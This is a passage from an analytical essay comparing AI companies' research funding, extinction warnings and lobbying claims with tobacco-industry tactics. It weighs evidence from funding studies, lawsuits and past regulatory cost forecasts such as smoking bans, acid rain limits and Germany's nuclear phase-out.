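Abdalla and Abdalla compared the tobacco companies' research grants with technology companies' funding of computer scientists. They looked up every tenure-track researcher in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had. Counting past employment and money received as a student raised that last share to 97%.

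Companies seem to have funded ethicists at the same rate as other people who work on AI, so the 58% is weak evidence that they sought out ethicists in particular. The same tables show that 48 of the 83 AI researchers with known funding, also 58%, had taken such money. The study could not establish the funding of 118 people, so the share of the whole group known to have received money directly was only 29%.

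Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money influences research without anybody intending it, because researchers who need grants drift towards questions that funders like. They do not accuse the companies of trying to corrupt anyone, and say they could not prove such intent, since they know what the tobacco companies intended only because of litigation. Mohamed Abdalla discloses a past internship at Google and funding from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

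There is some evidence that companies deliberately interfered with their own research. According to Jones and Sunderland, Reuters found that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers and that reviewers had demanded changes to at least three papers on AI. They also describe Meta employees who said in 2025 that managers had stopped research on harm to children. These cases resemble how tobacco companies treated inconvenient results, but they concern Google's image and the safety of virtual reality and social media, not the downsides of regulating frontier models.

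Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, told Congress that the company had taken a page from Big Tobacco's playbook. He was talking about product design, as Abdalla and Abdalla note. Jones and Sunderland stretch the comparison when they write that he "admitted as much" about the industry's approach to politics.

### Companies that warn about their own product

The most obvious difference between the industries is that tobacco companies denied in 1954 that their product was dangerous, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction.

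Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the AI industry uses the warnings as a strategy. In his view, they draw attention away from problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and make it seem that only the companies can control what they have made. He points out that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In a September 2023 speech, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules designed by American companies.

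The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits the simpler one that new AI models made people more worried. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those dates, and people with no company to protect, such as Geoffrey Hinton, began to warn about extinction too. OpenAI's founders were already talking about the danger in 2015, before these products existed and when there was no AI Act to weaken. Kayser-Bril offers no document that reveals a plan, and suggests that the executives more likely just noticed how well the message worked.

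If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they had mixed results. The EU, California and New York adopted binding duties for developers of the most capable models. But when the EU loosened the AI Act in 2026, it kept the duties on general-purpose models and delayed the rules on hiring and exams, which deal with the present harms that Kayser-Bril cares about. That is what his theory would predict, though legislators attributed the delay to late standards.

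Not everyone in the industry issued warnings. Andreessen dismissed the danger, and the European executives who said in their 2023 letter that they knew little about the risks sounded more like the tobacco companies, which had called for further research. But in 1954 the cigarette makers already had studies linking their product to cancer. Nobody in 2023 had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe, so it was much easier to doubt the danger honestly.

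The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that OpenAI's February 2023 statement reminded him of an imaginary ExxonMobil that kept pumping oil while promising to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. He thought the promise more believable from OpenAI, because every bit of warming does some harm, whereas early chatbots might do almost none. But he objected that even harmless chatbots speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. This comparison seems to describe OpenAI better than the tobacco one, since it doesn't assume secret knowledge or lying, only that a company can believe in the danger and still keep finding reasons to put off the sacrifice.

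### Whether lawsuits have revealed anything similar

Lawsuits have begun to reveal AI companies' internal documents. In a copyright case brought by authors, the court unsealed messages in which Meta employees discussed downloading pirated books. One internal document contained a warning that press coverage of this could weaken Meta's negotiating position with regulators. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court released private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman worried that a promise to remain a non-profit could turn out to be a lie.

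Neither of these papers shows a company privately rejecting an argument it used against regulation, though both are embarrassing and Meta's shows that the company considered regulators when it decided how to handle bad news. The equivalent of the tobacco papers would be a memo in which OpenAI's staff concluded that SB 1047 would not drive engineers out of California, written before the company said it would.

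The lack of such a memo is only weak evidence of sincerity. The tobacco documents did not come out until 40 years after the "Frank Statement". Copyright lawsuits also give lawyers little reason to ask for lobbying papers, so a memo like this would be more likely to come from a leak or a government investigation.

### What a motive can show

If the charge is right and a company would make its argument whether or not it was true, the fact that the company makes it is almost no evidence of whether it is true. If a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and the company would make it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise the probability that it is true from 50% to only about 51%. The probability would fall only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true.

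A speaker's motive can be a reason not to take their word for a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. The same reasoning explains the dispute over extinction warnings. People usually believe a statement that harms the speaker's interests, because the speaker has little reason to make it unless it is true. If Kayser-Bril is right that the warnings help the companies, the warnings lose this extra credibility, and the danger has to be judged on other grounds.

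A company's motive matters more when it controls the evidence. Only the AI companies know how many days each safety rule has delayed them, so outsiders should be wary if the companies publish the bad cases and keep the rest private. Companies can also make some of their predictions come true, as R.J. Reynolds did with smuggling. When Meta said that European rules would keep its models out of Europe, Meta itself decided to withhold them. That was legal, and the rules may have been to blame, but Meta's decision is poor independent evidence that they were.

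Companies also question their critics' motives. Google once dismissed a critical report partly because the group that wrote it had received money from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google was in effect agreeing that corporate money distorts research.

### Warnings that proved wrong, and one that proved right

The record of past warnings is a better guide than motive. The tobacco industry long claimed that smoking bans would reduce jobs and profits at restaurants and bars, according to *The Control of Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. *Smoke-Free Law Associated With Higher-Than-Expected Taxable Retail Sales for Bars and Taverns*, a study of Washington State, cites more than a dozen earlier studies, none of which found harm to restaurants and bars. Some studies report losses, but *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies*, a review of 37 studies,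 found that these often relied on weak methods, such as asking hotel managers for their impressions without checking the accounts.

Power companies made a similar mistake about acid rain. Before Congress limited sulphur dioxide in 1990, industry forecasts put the cost of cutting it as high as $1,500 a ton. For most of the following decade, permits to emit a ton sold for between $100 and $200. The low price was partly luck, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal more affordable.

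Government forecasts of what rules will cost also tend to be too high. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, and found that the predicted total was too high for 14 and too low for only three. However, the predicted cost of each unit of pollution control was often about right. The totals were too high largely because the rules had achieved less than expected, so their benefits were probably smaller too. It would therefore be a mistake to halve an industry's estimate of a rule's cost and leave the promised fall in risk unchanged.

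Germany's nuclear phase-out is a case in which the warning was correct. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government quickly shut eight reactors and decided to close the rest. Critics said that power companies would burn more coal instead, and that the pollution would kill people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated how power stations would have operated if the reactors had stayed open, and concluded that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at around $12 billion a year, far more than the highest estimates of what Germany had saved in accident risk and nuclear waste. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion but reached the same conclusion.

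The reactors' owners stood to lose a great deal from the closures, so anyone who judged the warning by who benefited from it would have dismissed it. But the warning was a good argument because people could check each step in advance. They knew how much electricity the reactors produced and which power stations had spare capacity, and they had estimates of deaths per unit of coal power. Few arguments against AI rules between 2023 and 2025 gave people as much to check.

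### The funding of safety advocates

Opponents of regulation, in turn, accuse wealthy donors of funding the fear of AI. Much of the money for AI safety research and advocacy did come from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz largely financed. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed dozens of fellows in congressional offices and committees.

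Jones and Sunderland count these fellowships as technology industry influence on Congress. Others have complained that the fellowships gave people worried about extinction too much influence over AI policy. These complaints imply nearly opposite effects on legislation. The funding alone can't show which is right, and Jones and Sunderland do not name a bill that a Horizon fellow changed.

A critic could point to the donors' own interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and he was setting up xAI when he signed the institute's pause letter. The merits of the letter's proposal did not depend on his signature, though a critic could argue that the pause would have helped him catch up.

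Abdalla and Abdalla's point about unintended influence applies here too. A young researcher who depends on a foundation concerned with extinction has a reason to study extinction instead of, say, errors in hiring software, and may never hear from anyone who thinks the risk is negligible. Birhane and colleagues are in a similar position, because their laboratory at Trinity College Dublin receives grants from foundations such as Luminate and the European AI & Society Fund. They disclose this, and it has no bearing on whether they counted the articles correctly.
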